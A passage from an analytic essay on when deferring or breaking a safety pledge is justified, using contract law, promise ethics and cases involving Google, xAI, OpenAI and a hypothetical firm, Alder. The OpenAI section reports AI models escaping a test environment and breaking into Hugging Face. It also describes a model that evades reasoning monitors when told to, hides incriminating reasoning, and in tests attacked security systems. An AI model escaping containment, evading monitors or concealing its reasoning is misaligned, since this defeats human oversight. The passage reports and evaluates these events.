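English judges have had to decide when a delay is serious enough to end a contract. In the *Hong Kong Fir* case (1962), a company had hired a ship for two years and lost about twenty weeks to breakdowns and repairs. The Court of Appeal held that the company could claim damages but could not cancel, because most of the two years remained. In *Bunge v Tradax* (1981), buyers of soya bean meal had to give the sellers fifteen days' notice of when their ship would be ready to load, and gave it a few days late. The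 House of Lords allowed the sellers to cancel, partly because the sellers could not choose a loading port until they had the notice. So even a short delay can justify cancelling a contract when the other side cannot take its next step until the late party acts.

A temporary obstacle, like the fire at the tester's laboratory, normally only suspends a duty. Under section 269 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, such **temporary impracticability** ends the duty only if performing afterwards would be materially more burdensome than if the obstacle had never arisen. If a flood keeps a builder off a site for a month, the builder must start work when the water goes down. If the site stays under water for three years and wages have doubled by then, the builder may no longer have to do the work.

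The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on which nearly every American state bases its law on sales of goods, adds a duty to give notice. Under section 2-615, a seller's delay is not a breach if an unexpected event has made timely delivery impracticable, but the seller must notify the buyer in good time. A seller who can still supply part of what it owes must divide this fairly among its customers and tell them what to expect. Once notified of a serious or indefinite delay, the buyer can end the contract or accept new terms under section 2-616.

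Announcing in advance that one will not perform is different from needing more time. Section 250 of the *Restatement* treats such an announcement as a **repudiation** if the breach would be serious enough, and it treats a voluntary act that leaves the promisor unable to perform the same way. Under section 256, the promisor can retract a repudiation, but the retraction must reach the other party before they materially change their position because of the repudiation or say that they consider it final.

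*Taylor v. Johnston* (1975) shows how hard it can be to tell postponement from refusal. Taylor had booked a stallion to breed with his two mares in 1966. Johnston, the stallion's owner, sold it and wrote that Taylor was released from his reservations. When Taylor objected, Johnston arranged for the breeding to take place in Kentucky, where the staff repeatedly put off Taylor's mares in favour of mares belonging to other owners. In June Taylor gave up and used a different stallion. The Supreme Court of California held that Johnston had retracted his refusal, and that the later postponements were not a second refusal because the breeding could still have taken place that year.

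If a seller misses a delivery date, the United Nations sales convention of 1980 lets the buyer set an additional period of reasonable length and end the contract if the seller still has not delivered when it expires. The public has no such power over Alder, so Alder has to set a time limit itself.

### Six tests for a deferral

These rules, and the purpose of a safeguard, suggest six tests for whether a deferral is justified:

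1. The promisor gives notice before performance is due, while people can still change their plans.
2. A real obstacle prevents performance on time. The ordinary cost of waiting is not one.
3. The promisor sets a new date, or a condition that others can check. If it only says "soon", nobody can tell whether it is late or has given up.
4. Other measures protect people in the meantime, as far as possible against the same danger.
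5. The promisor takes no irreversible step before it performs. Otherwise it may be too late for performance to do any good.
6. The promisor does not keep renewing the delay. A second extension needs a better explanation than the first, and a promisor that wants a third should usually stop whatever the safeguard was meant to protect people from.

The last test is needed because each extension can look reasonable by itself. Suppose Alder's tester says in July that it has an 80% chance of finishing within six weeks, fails, then gives the same estimate twice more and fails both times. If the estimates were sound and independent, three failures in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. After the third, users have good reason to doubt either the estimates or that anyone is trying to finish.

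Alder could easily pass some of these tests. It could announce in early May that the report will be late and set 15 July as the new date. It could also keep the model on its own servers, where it can still withdraw it, and promise to do that if the report has not appeared by then.

Alder's plan fails the second test. The tester's delay prevents Alder from publishing the report in May, but Alder could still hold back the model. It would be using an obstacle to one half of its pledge as an excuse for abandoning the other half. A good announcement would make the June release less harmful and more honest, but would not justify it.

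If the older model were giving patients dangerous doses and Alder had no safer way to protect them, the obstacle would be real. Interim protection would matter most. Alder could give the new model only to hospitals where a pharmacist checks every prescription, share the tester's unfinished findings with those hospitals, and withhold the model from everyone else until July. Most of the public would still have the protection Alder promised.

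Alder could also let adult volunteers try the model in June, after telling them what no one outside the company had checked. This would still depart from a pledge that covers every release, but the departure would be small if the volunteers' use of the model endangered no one else.

### Google's model card and xAI's framework

Two AI companies were late with safety documents in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on 25 March without a model card. A model card describes what a model can do, its limits and the results of safety tests. Google had told the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new public models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had also joined fifteen other companies in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include promises to be transparent with the public about safety.

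On 3 April 2025 Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental, had already tested the model for safety, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller one on 28 April. In August sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

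The word "experimental" could have justified the delay if it had meant a small trial. But the public faces the same risks whatever a company calls its release, so the parliamentarians had the stronger argument on that point. Google did publish the card before the model became generally available in June, which was sooner than Doshi had said it would. The safeguard was late, but Google clearly still meant to supply it.

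xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had also signed the commitments in Seoul, which required a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It published a draft that month. The draft applied only to future models not yet in development, and xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months, which meant by 10 May. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that the date had passed, and TechCrunch reported that xAI had not acknowledged this on its official channels. xAI released a much more capable model, Grok 4, on 9 July, which safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised because no safety report came with it. The finished framework appeared on 20 August, 102 days late and six weeks after Grok 4.

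| Test | Google's model card | xAI's finished framework |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before it was due | No, Google explained nine days after the release | No |
| Real obstacle | None that Google named | None that xAI named |
| New date or condition | Yes, general availability | No |
| Interim protection | Safety tests whose results the public could not yet see | A draft that covered no existing model |
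| No irreversible step | Google released the model but could still withdraw it | xAI released a more capable model during the delay |
| No serial renewal | Passed | One missed date, with no request for more time |

Neither company met the second test, so neither delay was justified. xAI's was worse because a stated date had passed and, for more than three months, outsiders could not tell whether the company had deferred its pledge or dropped it. Publishing the framework in August ended the delay, but too late to guide the decision to release Grok 4.

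### The Astra case

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is harder to judge, because the company plainly slowed down, but it is unclear whether it slowed as much as it had pledged. The first version of its safety framework, from December 2023, allowed further development only of models whose risk was "high" or lower after safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI tied the limit to what a model can do. Its new rule was to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

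In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that Astra, an unreleased model, was not involved. But on the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from new tests that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and said it was tightening its security controls and pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios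 reports in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that OpenAI also told the White House it planned to delay the release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra. It was continuing smaller-scale training and tests to check the safeguards and gather evidence about how the models behaved. The company also said that day that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

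OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

The two-week pause is weaker evidence that OpenAI kept its pledge than it appears. OpenAI says the pause followed the Hugging Face incident but does not say when it began, so it may have started, or even finished, before anyone at the company suspected that Astra was Critical. The selective pause of 7 August and the longer hold on the largest run match the pledge more closely.

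### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI can make a good case that it kept its pledge in full. The instruction to halt applies only until the company has specified a Critical standard. After that, the framework allows development to continue as long as safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If OpenAI had worked out the necessary controls by 7 August, partly because of the July break-in, it could properly stop the work that fell short of them and continue the rest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, describes such an arrangement, in which work that did not comply stopped until it did.

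This defence is weakest on timing. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it was still implementing the stricter controls. On 18 August it wrote that over the weeks since the break-in it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements, but it did not say when it had finished defining them. If it had not yet specified a Critical standard on 7 August, its own rule required it to halt all further development of Astra, including work that met the controls it had so far. Axios reported that the framework required OpenAI to "slow down" development, but the framework uses the word "halt".

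OpenAI could reply that some of the work was necessary for safety. A driver who promises not to use a car until its brakes are fixed can still roll it across the garage to test them. The company could hardly design safeguards for Astra without running it, and it moved safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first. This argument would justify tests and small training runs meant to check the safeguards, but not work intended mainly to make Astra more capable. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that work continued.

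On the published evidence, OpenAI did most, and possibly all, of what it had pledged, and nobody has shown a breach. The company estimated that the new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used, and it reported great expense and delays to its research. It also disclosed the August test results, which a company that meant to ignore its framework could have withheld.

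Outsiders were also fairly generous. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who called the pause a positive sign. In her view, pacing means companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than waiting for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but said how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment from inside the company. Forlini was more cautious about the new protections because OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the break-in.

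The protections during that period had limits. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and were meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If staff couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the work. But OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers told it to.

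In simulated tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a difficult task, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. These results give some reason to trust Astra, but OpenAI warned that not failing these tests does not prove the model is reliable everywhere.

### When did the duty begin?

Astra may have had Critical capability for days or weeks before the night OpenAI's staff decided that it might be dangerous. If the duty to halt begins when the model gains that capability, OpenAI may have departed from its pledge in July without knowing it. If the duty begins only with a finding that the model has the capability, OpenAI had no duty to halt on 7 August, when it still said only that it could not rule out Critical capability.

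OpenAI's wording mostly supports the first reading. It requires safeguards when a model under development "reaches" the Critical threshold, without adding "as determined by us". It also calls for extreme caution with models that OpenAI forecasts will reach that level, and for work on safeguards to begin before any formal finding. If the duty began only with that finding, a company could too easily avoid it by postponing its tests and continuing to train.

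But nobody can act on a fact they have no means of knowing. A restaurant that promises not to serve spoiled fish breaks its promise when it serves some, even if the fish looked and smelled fresh. It has an excuse, though, if it stored and checked the fish properly. Similarly, a company that trained a Critical model would have a good excuse if careful tests had missed the danger, but not if it had avoided testing.

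A company that promises to halt at a danger level therefore has a duty to check often enough whether its model has reached that level, and to act once there is a serious possibility that it has. OpenAI met the second part of that duty when it acted on 7 August without waiting for certainty. It is harder to say whether OpenAI tested early enough, because the framework requires evaluations before deployment, but during development only if the company's forecasts suggest a severe risk.

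The evidence was also mixed, so some delay in reaching a finding is understandable. OpenAI's own experts watched Astra break into a widely used browser. It took 29 hours to break into a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 to break into the official version. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, saw it solve 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Reasonable people could have disagreed for a while about whether this was High or Critical, but it clearly called for caution.

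The large run is more troubling because it was training future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted it four days before telling the public that Astra had reached the Critical level, so outsiders who thought the new requirements were too weak for such a model had no chance to object first. The framework did not promise them that chance, but a company that asks the public to trust its own finding has good reason to publish that finding before it resumes training.

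### The framework after Astra

In April 2025 OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level before the update. This was a failed forecast, not a breach, but it still let down readers of the 2025 framework. An appendix gave examples of High safeguards, so readers could reasonably expect something similar for Critical safeguards before they were needed.

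OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would change the framework, but gave no date for the change. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for structured safety arguments during training and said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* again described OpenAI's current safeguards. Such descriptions are useful, but a company can change its practice more easily than a rule it has asked others to rely on.

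The old instruction to halt also applies to biological weapons and to AI that improves itself, and OpenAI can still follow it in those areas after Astra. In the system card, OpenAI said it was beginning to prepare for a model that reaches the Critical level in biology and had convened 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to discuss the dangers. If OpenAI publishes a Critical standard for biology before it has such a model, it will avoid repeating its delay in cybersecurity. If it removes the instruction to halt without putting a comparable limit in its place, it will have escaped its commitment rather than postponed it.

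## Does it matter why the promisor departs?

Suppose Alder's older model really is giving patients dangerous doses, and no safer step than releasing the new model would protect them. Alder releases the new model on 1 June, and Alder's chief executive tells the press that patients could not wait. But she had told the board that the company needed the sales, and the board hardly mentioned patients. The release protects the same people whatever her motives, so it is not obvious that those motives make it wrong.

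Alder may also have had bad motives when it made the pledge. If Alder never meant to keep it, the pledge was deceptive, and nothing that happened in May can justify that deception.

### Insincere promises

Someone who makes a promise normally implies that they intend to keep it. American courts therefore treat a promise made without that intention as a kind of deceit, called **promissory fraud**. In *New Rules for Promissory Fraud*, the legal scholars Ayres and Klass (2006) build on their book *Insincere Promises* to propose how this law should work. A victim can recover compensation and also punitive damages, which are rarely available for an ordinary breach of contract.

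English courts had accepted by 1885 that people can lie about their intentions. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*, decided that year, a company's directors invited the public to lend it money, supposedly to improve its buildings, buy horses and vans, and expand its trade in fish, when they really wanted the money to pay pressing debts. The Court of Appeal held them liable for deceit. Lord Justice Bowen, whom Ayres and Klass quote, said that what someone intends is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion".

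It is hard to prove that a promisor never intended to perform. A broken promise is never enough, because the promisor may have meant to keep it and later changed their mind. Ayres and Klass list other evidence, such as a very short time between promise and breach, no preparation to perform, and similar promises that the promisor broke without explanation. Daily Journal's *The promise is the lie* describes stronger evidence in *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996). An employer had promised a recruit a secure job and significant pay rises. The recruit alleged that the employer was already planning a merger that would eliminate the job, and that its own policy limited rises to 2% or 3% a year. The Supreme Court of California let the fraud claim proceed.

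Many insincere promisors intend to perform, but only if doing so remains easy. In *Hillcrest Center v. Rone* (1997), the owner of a commercial building told a tenant that she intended to buy the lot next door for parking. In fact, she meant to buy it only if she found a tenant for a new building there. The Supreme Court of Alabama upheld a jury's finding of fraud.

Yet every intention has conditions. The owner would not have bought the lot if a flood had destroyed it, and nobody would call her a liar for not mentioning floods. In *A Conditional Intent to Perform*, Klass (2009) distinguishes two kinds of condition by how the promisor plans. The promisor takes a **background condition** for granted, but treats a **foreground condition** as an open question and so also plans for not performing. In one of Klass's cases, the owners of a shopping mall in Hawaii leased space to a food business in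 January 1972. The tenants arranged finance, ordered equipment and hired chefs. The owners knew this but kept offering the space to others, and in June 1973 they told the tenants that it was no longer available. They had apparently meant to honour the lease only if nobody offered them more.

Suppose Alder's board decided on the day of the pledge that it would wait for testers only if the wait was short. Suppose also that companies that fully intend to keep such a pledge do so 90% of the time, and that there is a 60% chance of a short wait. The chance that Alder will keep its pledge is then 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. But a company that may not wait has less reason to book its tester early. If late booking reduces the chance of a short wait to 50%, the chance that Alder will keep its pledge falls to 45%.

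Ayres and Klass propose that courts should normally take a promise to mean that performance is at least 50% likely. Alder's pledge would pass that test if the chance of performance were 54% and fail it at 45%, but in both cases Alder has misled people about what it intends. Klass adds that the promisor's planning is informative. If Alder thinks a long wait is likely enough to plan for, a hospital choosing a supplier would want to know.

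Ayres and Klass are more lenient towards a promisor who would stop if costs rose than towards one who would stop for a better offer, but only if the promisor has no special reason to expect the event and it is not especially important to the transaction. Alder would fail the first condition if it knew that testers often run late, and it would fail the second because people wanted the pledge to make it accept the cost of waiting. If Alder says in June that it always meant to keep the pledge only as long as that was affordable, it is admitting that the pledge was insincere, unless it stated that limit when it made the pledge.

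If the tester happens to finish early, Alder keeps its pledge, and there is usually no legal remedy because nobody has suffered a loss. Alder has still wronged the hospitals that chose it because of the pledge, since they bore a risk they had not agreed to.

### Promising against the odds

A promisor can also be sincere and still have good reason to doubt that they will keep the promise. Alder's board may fully intend to wait for testers while knowing that other AI companies have weakened similar pledges under pressure. Marušić asks whether such promises are irresponsible in *Promising against the Evidence* (2013). Saying "I will" seems insincere if the promisor believes they may well fail, but believing they will succeed seems to ignore the evidence.

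Marušić's answer depends on whether the action is up to the promisor. In *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, he gave Marshall the example of someone who wants to run a marathon that allots places by lottery. The runner has an 80% chance of getting a place and, with a place, an 80% chance of running. The runner can only predict the lottery result, but whether to keep training is the runner's own decision. Marušić thinks people should settle such questions by asking whether the thing is worth doing, not by forecasting their own behaviour. The evidence still matters because it shows how difficult the task will be and how much effort it will need.

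Marušić is therefore suspicious of promises to try. Someone who says "I promise to try to be faithful to you" suggests that something might prevent them, even though they would fail only if they stopped trying. He compares this to bad faith, the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's term for denying one's own freedom.

Alder cannot control when the tester finishes, so it can reasonably promise only to try to get a report by May. But Alder decides whether to release the model, so saying "We will try not to release without a report" would wrongly suggest that the release is outside its control.

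D'Cruz (2015), in *Promising to Try*, replies that responsible people often promise only to try when they see a significant chance of failure. That is the more honest course for someone who can't do better. But a hospital learns little from "we will try", which gives it neither a commitment nor the odds of success. Alder could instead make the outright promise easier to keep, for example by requiring the tester's approval before the model can go on sale. That would also help because different people may be running Alder by June, a difficulty Marušić's runner does not face.

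### The right act for the wrong reason

The chief executive who released the new model for the sales it would bring is a different case, because Alder had a sufficient reason to release it but she acted on another one. In *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts*, Gibbard imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely to get good publicity. The tyrant deserves no admiration, but he has done what morality requires, and it would be absurd to tell him he may not spare the man for publicity.

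Gibbard uses the example to introduce Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008), which distinguishes the permissibility of an act from its meaning, which is what the agent's reasons show about their attitude to other people. Lillehammer's *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (2010) explains that someone deciding what to do asks whether an act is permissible, and the answer normally depends on the facts of the situation. Someone judging a decision can also ask whether the agent considered the right things. A person who breaks a promise for selfish reasons has decided badly, but Scanlon thinks the act is normally wrong because of the promise, not the selfishness.

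Scanlon allows that intentions sometimes affect permissibility. They can help predict what the agent will do next. If Alder is interested only in sales, it is more likely to sell the model to customers who don't need it and less likely to publish the report in July. Intentions also matter when someone misrepresents them, or when others cooperate only because they assume a certain motive. The chief executive misled the press about why Alder released the model. If hospitals agreed to use it without a report because they trusted her concern for patients, she took advantage of them as well. On Scanlon's view, she wronged people by deceiving them, but this does not make it wrong to replace the dangerous model.

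Lillehammer doubts that motive and permissibility are always separable. He imagines telling your friends, truthfully and in front of you, that judges threw you out of a talent competition in disgust. If he does this just to humiliate you, his intention helps make it an act of humiliation, and this seems enough to explain why it is wrong. He also questions one of Scanlon's arguments, that people can choose their actions but not what they see as a reason. Someone who thinks two aims equally reasonable can apparently choose between them. These objections are plausible for insults and threats but have less force in the case of Alder's release, which would replace a dangerous model whatever Alder's managers were thinking.

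On the opposing view, a person is justified only if they act for the reason that justifies the act. The legal philosopher John Gardner defended this view in *Justifications and Reasons* (1996). The standard example is *R v Dadson* (1850). Dadson, a constable guarding a wood in England from thieves, saw a man named Waters leave with stolen wood. He called on Waters to stop and shot him in the leg when he ran. The law then allowed a constable to shoot an escaping felon if there was no other way to arrest him. Stealing wood was a felony only for someone with two earlier convictions. Waters had them, but Dadson did not know that. The court upheld Dadson's conviction for the shooting because he had not known the fact that might have justified it.

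The American criminal lawyer Paul Robinson has argued that someone in Dadson's position should be guilty at most of an attempt, since the law permitted what he actually did. Even if the court was right, the case has limited reach because Dadson did not know the relevant fact. Alder's case would be similar if it had released the model for the sake of sales and discovered only afterwards that the older one was harming patients. But the chief executive knew about the patients and was not moved by it, and *Dadson* does not settle whether that knowledge is enough.

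Promises add a complication that is absent from Gibbard's tyrant case. On Raz's account, a promise excludes certain reasons for not performing, so Alder's promisees can demand that it not act on those reasons. They therefore have some complaint against Alder for letting revenue decide, even though the danger to patients would have justified the same release. But that complaint cannot mean that Alder should have left patients with the dangerous model until its managers felt more compassion. The better conclusion is that the release was permissible, that lying about it was wrong, and that people may reasonably trust Alder less. The release was also not a defection, because a defection has to be a breach.

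Most real decisions have mixed motives, and lawyers have a useful test for them. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a school board declined to renew a teacher's contract, citing his call to a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress, which was free speech, and his obscene gestures at students. The US Supreme Court held that the board could defend itself by showing that it would have made the same decision without the call. Alder could similarly ask whether it would have released the model for the patients alone, and it should also ask whether it would have done so for the sales alone. If the answer to both is yes, the June release is justified, but nobody should expect Alder to wait next time.

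### When a change of mind is the temptation

Some promisors deceive only themselves. In May, Alder's managers may sincerely conclude that outside reports are less useful than they had thought. Two definitions from the philosopher Richard Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* help us think about such changes of mind. A **resolution** is an intention meant to stand firm against desires the person expects to have later. Weakness of will is unreasonably revising a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat.

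Revising a resolution is not always weak-willed. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, should drink if the thirst becomes far worse than expected. People may also revise a resolution because they no longer believe the facts it was based on, but Holton makes an exception if the new belief is a rationalisation produced by the temptation. A smoker who decides, on the first morning without cigarettes, that the medical evidence is weaker than people say is probably rationalising.

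Holton distinguishes reconsidering a resolution from revising it. Once a smoker who has resolved to quit reopens the question, one more cigarette may really look like the better choice, since it will give pleasure and do little harm. A resolution therefore works mainly by giving the person a reason not to reopen the question when the desire they expected prompts them to. Holton defends this habit on practical grounds, since people who have it generally do better at achieving their long-term aims.

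*Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) raises the objection that temptation can weaken the intention not to reconsider as easily as it weakens the original intention. A company can partly avoid this problem by having someone who does not feel the same pressure decide whether to reopen a pledge.

A harder question is whether a resolution should survive once it has served its purpose. In Gregory Kavka's puzzle, someone will pay you a fortune on Tuesday if, on Monday, you sincerely intend to drink a mild poison on Wednesday. By Wednesday you have the money, and drinking the poison will only make you ill. Michael Bratman, the philosopher whose theory of intention Holton builds on, thinks it would be irrational to keep your resolution. Holton agrees that you should change your mind if you reconsider, but finds it harder to say whether you should reconsider. In a review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting,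 Waiting*, Ginet suggests that this differs from ordinary temptation because the smoker expects on Monday that any later change of mind will be a mistake, whereas the person facing the poison expects it to be correct.

To apply Ginet's distinction to Alder, we can ask whether, on the day it made the pledge, it would have regarded its later reasoning as a mistake. If Alder said then that it wanted outside reports because release dates distort a company's judgement, its conclusion in May is the mistake it predicted. It would not have regarded it as a mistake to reason from evidence that the older model was harming patients. As in the poison case, Alder already has the benefit by May, in this case trust, and would prefer not to carry out its pledge. But the people who trusted Alder have a claim to the report, whereas nobody has a claim that you drink the poison.

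### What people do in experiments

Economists have tested whether people keep promises because they gave their word or because they don't want to disappoint anyone. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008), pairs of participants exchanged messages before learning which of them would make a decision. The decider could keep €14 and leave the other person with nothing, or take €10 and roll a die that gave the other person a five-in-six chance of €12. Many participants promised to roll.

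Half of the deciders then got a new partner and could read the messages that partner had exchanged with someone else. The partner did not know about the switch, so some deciders faced a person who expected them to roll because another participant had promised to. Of the deciders who had made a promise to their own partner, 73% rolled, compared with 54% when someone else had made the promise. The two groups of deciders had similar beliefs about what their partners expected, so expectations alone cannot explain the difference. People seem to care about keeping their own word, and perhaps less about keeping a promise someone else made.

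A later experiment by Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer (2017) found that expectations also matter, because promisors behaved more generously when they thought the other person was counting on them more. If that is right, a company may find its pledge easier to break if it lowers expectations first. On most accounts of promising, lowering expectations would not weaken the obligation.

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, studied a different way to make selfishness comfortable. In the basic version, a participant chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each. Fourteen of nineteen participants (74%) chose the equal split. In another version, participants knew their own payoffs, but the stranger's might be swapped, so that taking the $6 would give the stranger $5 instead of $1. They could find out at no cost by clicking a button.

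Fourteen of the 32 participants, or 44%, did not click. In the half of cases where the payoffs were the same as in the basic version, only six of 16 participants, or 38%, chose the equal split. The samples were small and the sums trivial, but Larson and Capra's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009) confirmed the finding in an experiment where the researchers could not tell who had chosen what. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes another version in which the stranger lost out only if two deciders both chose selfishly, which made each much more likely to do so.

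For Alder's managers, the equivalent of pressing the button is emailing the tester to ask for interim findings. If they suspect that the answer would oblige them to hold the model back, they may prefer not to ask, and then say truthfully in June that they knew of no serious fault. Their ignorance does not excuse them, because they could easily have found out.

### Signs of pretext

A **pretext** is a stated reason that did not motivate the person who gives it. Outsiders cannot see what motivated Alder's managers, and it can be hard to say whose motives count as the company's. But outsiders can compare the stated reason with what Alder did and when. Suppose Alder again says that it released the new model in June to protect patients, and nobody has seen what the chief executive told the board.

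**The promisor may look for a reason only after the commitment becomes burdensome.** Hospitals began reporting dangerous doses in February, but Alder first mentioned them in May, a week after learning that the tester would be late. This suggests that Alder looked for a reason once it wanted one. It does not show that the reason is bad, because the patients were in danger whether or not Alder cared. People also tend to examine their commitments when keeping them becomes burdensome, and some of the problems they find are real. Dated records can help here, as they can in the dispute over why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A memo from February urging an early replacement would count strongly in Alder's favour.

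**The reason may have applied just as well on the day of the pledge.** If Alder complains that outside testers are slow, and they were equally slow when it made the pledge, their slowness cannot explain why it changed its mind. This sign is good evidence against a claim that circumstances have changed, but weaker evidence of dishonesty, since Alder may have overlooked or underestimated the problem. An old fact can also be new to the promisor. If the older model had always had the fault but Alder learned of it only in April, the fault is a good reason to reconsider.

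Alder may also **not have tried cheaper ways to comply**. It could have paid the tester to add staff, asked a second laboratory to share the work, or warned hospitals to check every dose. A company that regrets having to break its pledge will normally look for such alternatives, and Klass's account explains why a company that was always ready to break it will not. But an option that looks cheap to outsiders may be technically impossible, and managers dealing with an emergency can overlook alternatives. Evidence of effort can also mislead, since a single email to a laboratory known to be fully booked proves very little.

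The most useful sign is that **the departure is wider than the reason supports**. The danger to patients might justify supplying the new model to hospitals that use the old one, but not selling it to law firms and schools on the same day or deleting the pledge from Alder's website. Outsiders do not need to guess at motives to judge these extra steps, which are unjustified even if Alder was entirely sincere. The managers may still have cared about the patients and taken the opportunity to make money as well.

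These signs are stronger together than alone, but only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose an observer initially thinks pretext and sincerity are equally likely, and that 80% of pretexts and 50% of sincere reasons appear only after the cost does. Seeing that sign raises the probability of pretext to about 62%. If 60% of pretexts but only 15% of sincere reasons come with a departure that is too wide, seeing both signs raises it to about 86%. The second figure would be lower if the same hurried week in May explained both signs.

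A company that plans its pretext well may show none of these signs, because its lawyers can date a memo early and draft a narrow exception. A sacrifice is much harder to fake. If Alder supplied the new model only to the affected hospitals and charged them nothing until the report appeared, it would give up nearly all the profit it could gain by releasing early, and outsiders would have little reason to think profit was the motive.

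## Who in a company may suspend a pledge, and does a role excuse breach?

Alder's chief executive wanted the sales from a June release. Suppose one of her directors wanted to protect patients, another trusted her, and all three voted to release the model. It is hard to say which of their reasons was Alder's. The pledge raises a similar difficulty, because the people who break it may not be the people who made it. A policy team may draft it, a board may approve it, and people who joined years later may abandon it.

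### Can a company promise or intend anything?

The American philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company can act for reasons of its own through what he called a **corporate internal decision structure**. This structure consists of an organisation chart, which determines who may decide what, and rules for recognising a decision as the company's, usually because it followed the proper procedure and fits established policy. Directors may also have private reasons, such as a bribe or a wish to please the chair, but French did not count these as the company's.

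On this account, Alder's motive for releasing the model was sales, because that was the reason its chief executive gave the board, whatever she told the press. The account works less well if she cited concern for patients in the board papers only as a cover, because it would then attribute to Alder a motive that nobody there had.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit count a group as an agent if it forms views about the world, has goals, and acts on both fairly consistently over time. People can hold it responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge what would be right, and has enough control to act on that judgement. Alder meets these conditions because its board can ask whether a June release would break the pledge and can stop the release if it would.

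Sceptics reply that only a company's members act. Manuel Velasquez argued in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983) that an act belongs to whoever forms the intention and carries it out with their own body. A company has no body, so he thought people could attribute intentions to it only figuratively. He also feared that holding the company responsible would let guilty managers escape blame.

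That fear is reasonable, but people can blame the managers as well as the company. Promises are harder for the sceptic to explain. If only a company's members act, Alder's pledge was a promise by the directors who approved it, and it would bind nobody once the last of them had left. The hospitals never thought they were dealing with those particular people. A sceptic can answer that each new director takes on the obligations of the office, as a new trustee does. But then the pledge outlasts the people who made it, and we can judge a departure from it without deciding whether companies have minds.

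### Three directors and two questions

Suppose Alder also has a policy of pausing if a model has crossed a danger threshold and its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic's original pledge to pause had much the same form. Alder's three directors all accept the policy but disagree about the facts.

| | Has the model crossed the threshold? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Should Alder pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
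| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

If the board votes only on whether to pause, the motion loses two to one. Yet a majority thinks the model has crossed the threshold, a majority thinks the safeguards are inadequate, and everyone agrees that Alder must pause if both are true. Alder therefore departs from what its directors' majority views require, although no director is inconsistent, dishonest or in favour of breaking the pledge. If the board never votes on the separate questions, the directors may not notice the conflict.

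The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this pattern in courts with several judges. In 2002 List and Pettit proved more generally that no voting method can always produce a complete and consistent set of answers under three conditions. The method must accept any consistent opinions the directors hold, give each director equal weight, and settle every question by the same rule, based only on their opinions about that question.

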